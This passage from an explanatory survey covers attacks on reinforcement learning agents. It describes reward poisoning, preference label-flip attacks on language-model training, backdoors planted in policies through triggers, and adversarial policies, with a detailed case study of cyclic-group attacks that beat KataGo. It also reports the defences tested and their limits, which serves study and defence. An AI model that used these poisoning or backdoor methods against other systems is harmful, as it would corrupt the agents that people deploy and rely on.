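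*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) applies an attack of this kind to an agent that controls part of a wireless network. The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and waits until the agent is doing well, judging by its recent rewards. The attacker then either reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. Shrinking only the rewards for good behaviour can make that behaviour look worse than the alternatives, whereas shrinking every reward by the same factor wouldn't change which policy is best.

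An attacker who poisons rewards cannot always teach a learner the policy they want. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies these limits in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards are a linear function of known features. For example, if the features of action C are the average of those of A and B, its predicted reward is always the average of theirs, so no false rewards can make the learner prefer C to both.

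*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies a related attack on language models, in which the attacker swaps labels that record which of two answers someone preferred. Its review of reinforcement learning also covers attackers who alter the agent's actions or how the environment responds. The best such attack can be found by solving a Markov decision process, as with false observations.

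Defences include learning algorithms designed to tolerate some corrupted data, and spot checks of the rewards. In the example with actions A and B, a learner that verified 20 randomly chosen rewards for A would almost certainly notice if the attacker had reversed 40% of A's rewards. Spot checks require a second, trustworthy measurement of the reward, which may be hard to get if the attacker controls the simulator.

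### Backdoors in policies

Like a backdoored classifier, a backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger appears. An attacker can plant the backdoor during training by adding the trigger to some observations and giving a high reward whenever the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) lists five earlier attacks, four of which alter both observations and rewards. It also describes how to add a backdoor after training by changing the policy's weights. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that protecting the rewards isn't enough, because a simulator's provider may be able to plant a backdoor without altering them.

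The victim could be someone who pays another company to train a policy or downloads a trained one. *PNAct* (2025) suggests that the trigger for such a policy could be as ordinary as a red sports car.

Most experiments on these backdoors have been in simulation, where the attacker can insert the same trigger every time. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested one on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The trigger was a printed patch, which looks different to the camera as the robot moves, so they used a diffusion model to generate many versions of the patch for training. They added these only in situations where the choice of action mattered most. The backdoor worked more reliably than those from earlier methods, and the robot still performed its normal task well.

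Two recent defences, *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026), work while the policy is running. The triggers they have to deal with include visible patches, but in some attacks the trigger is a particular series of actions, for example over four consecutive steps, so a filter that checks each observation separately might miss it. In a game, an opponent can make the triggering moves, after which the backdoored agent starts taking actions that make it lose. A defence has to react quickly in such cases, since a single wrong action may be enough to lose.

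## Opponents trained to exploit a policy, and the case of Go

An opponent can sometimes make a policy fail even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it or tampered with its observations. Few attackers can directly change the input to someone else's agent. A pedestrian can't edit the pixels in a self-driving car's camera but can choose where to walk, and a trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's market data. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to exploit one fixed policy through legal moves alone.

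Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this threat model. The attacker controls one player in a two-player game and wants to win. They can play as many games as they like against the victim, but never see its weights, and the victim doesn't learn during the attack. As with false observations, the fixed victim becomes part of the environment, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning. If the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim picks $a_\nu$ from its policy $\pi_\nu$, the next state $s'$ has probability

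$$p_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

Developers of safety-critical systems often freeze a model once they have tested it, so the assumption is realistic.

### Simulated robots

The victims were simulated robots that had learned through self-play, in which agents train against earlier versions of themselves or their opponents. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and the attackers for only 20 million. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

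To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. With this change, the runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, though it lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

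Retraining the runner against both the attacker and a normal blocker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first. The new attacker won by tripping the runner, which suggests the retraining had made the runner harder to confuse.

These robots were not especially good at their games, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Go programs, which play far better than people, provided a stronger test.

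### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then explores possible continuations with a tree search. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

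Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with a search of more than about 128 visits. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It trained much as KataGo did, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights against an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it faced later versions and then more search.

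The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker lured KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. A human referee might have scored these games differently, but KataGo had trained on the scoring rules used, and Wang and colleagues had configured it to use them. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Training another attacker against this patched version revealed a more serious weakness.

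### The cyclic group

The new attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could prevent the capture, for example by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

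The attack also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%. Search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

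Training the attacker took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, which is 14% of the estimated amount for KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. The attacker is nevertheless a poor player, and ranked at about the level of a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a 97% win rate normally means the winner is about 600 points stronger. The ratings fail here because beginners can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else.

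### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong Go player, did much better after studying the attacker's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attack developed on an open program can therefore work on a closed one.

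### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. One was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

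The other defence was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer. All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used one. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players.

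The table shows how newly trained attackers performed. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier versions it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
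| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It then can't capture one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. After KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the December cyclic attack to the training games, both attacks nearly stopped working. The May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to the gift attacker at 512 visits, and 3% of games to the older cyclic attacker at 4,096 visits. But an attacker that made larger rings still beat it most of the time.

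The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never played against it. The weakness appeared early in training and did not shrink as the transformer became stronger. This makes convolution an unlikely cause, though the transformer had only 16 layers and a deeper one might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is more likely. The 467% in the table reflects how little training the transformer had received. Adapting the original attacker to it took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself.

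### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of these experiments, emphasizes that the new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The best evidence comes from the nine-round defence. The attacker that beat it used 7,337 processor-days over its whole training history, more than three times as many as the original attacker, and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original. Two other attackers, trained without access to the intermediate rounds, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

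The increase was smaller for the May 2024 network. Its attacker used 3,671 processor-days in all, but only 293 of these, about 0.7% of the computing used to train the network, came after the 2023 attack it started from. Someone who already has a working attack may therefore be able to adapt it with little extra computing. Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, whereas imitating the earlier cyclic attack had taken him over 20 attempts at 512 visits.

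Defending against a known attack takes even less computation. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 processor-days, compared with 5,114 for the attackers. The difficulty for a defender is finding the attacks before someone else does. A reader commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the original attack, asked whether KataGo had one or two errors that training could fix or an endless supply. The results so far look more like the second. People see the rings as variations on one trick, and someone who can avoid one can avoid the others, but KataGo had to learn many of the variations separately. However, nine rounds may have been too few, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

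### KataGo since 2025

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced a software update in May 2026, and the notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to a transformer would by itself remove the weakness.

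In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a news report on the match, describes the deciding game as a cautious contest for territory, with no sign of a cyclic attack. Shin had a two-stone advantage and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Many observers had expected Shin to lose, since KataGo had usually beaten professionals with the same advantage. Pelrine, who is not a top professional, had beaten a KataGo program after giving it nine stones. The versions and settings differed, but the contrast shows that a player can gain much more from knowing a program's blind spot than from playing well.

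### Average skill and worst-case skill

A program's exploitability measures its worst-case skill. It is the difference between what the best possible opponent could achieve against the program's policy $\pi_\nu$ and what that opponent would achieve against perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi_\alpha}u(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)-u^*.$$

Here $u$ is the opponent's win rate and $u^*$ is its win rate when both sides play perfectly. If the players take turns going first, $u^*$ is 50%. The opponent won 97.3% of games, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47.3 percentage points. As with attacks on classifiers, a failed attack would not have proved that exploitability was low.

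In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a policy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program learns mainly from positions that its own style of play produces, against an opponent that shares its misjudgements. If a misjudged ring decided one normal game in 10,000, correcting the mistake would improve the program's average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Training would therefore put very little weight on correcting it, even though an attacker can try to create the ring in every game.

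This gap should be relatively easy to close in Go, because the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, the rules are exact, and perfect play would be both strong and robust. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may still be unusually vulnerable, and suggest trying the attack on strong AI systems in other games and settings. Training against a varied population of opponents might expose more weaknesses than self-play does. Other methods are designed specifically to produce policies that are hard to exploit. A program using one of these methods has beaten professional poker players, and researchers have scaled a related approach to Stratego, a board game with even more possible games than Go.
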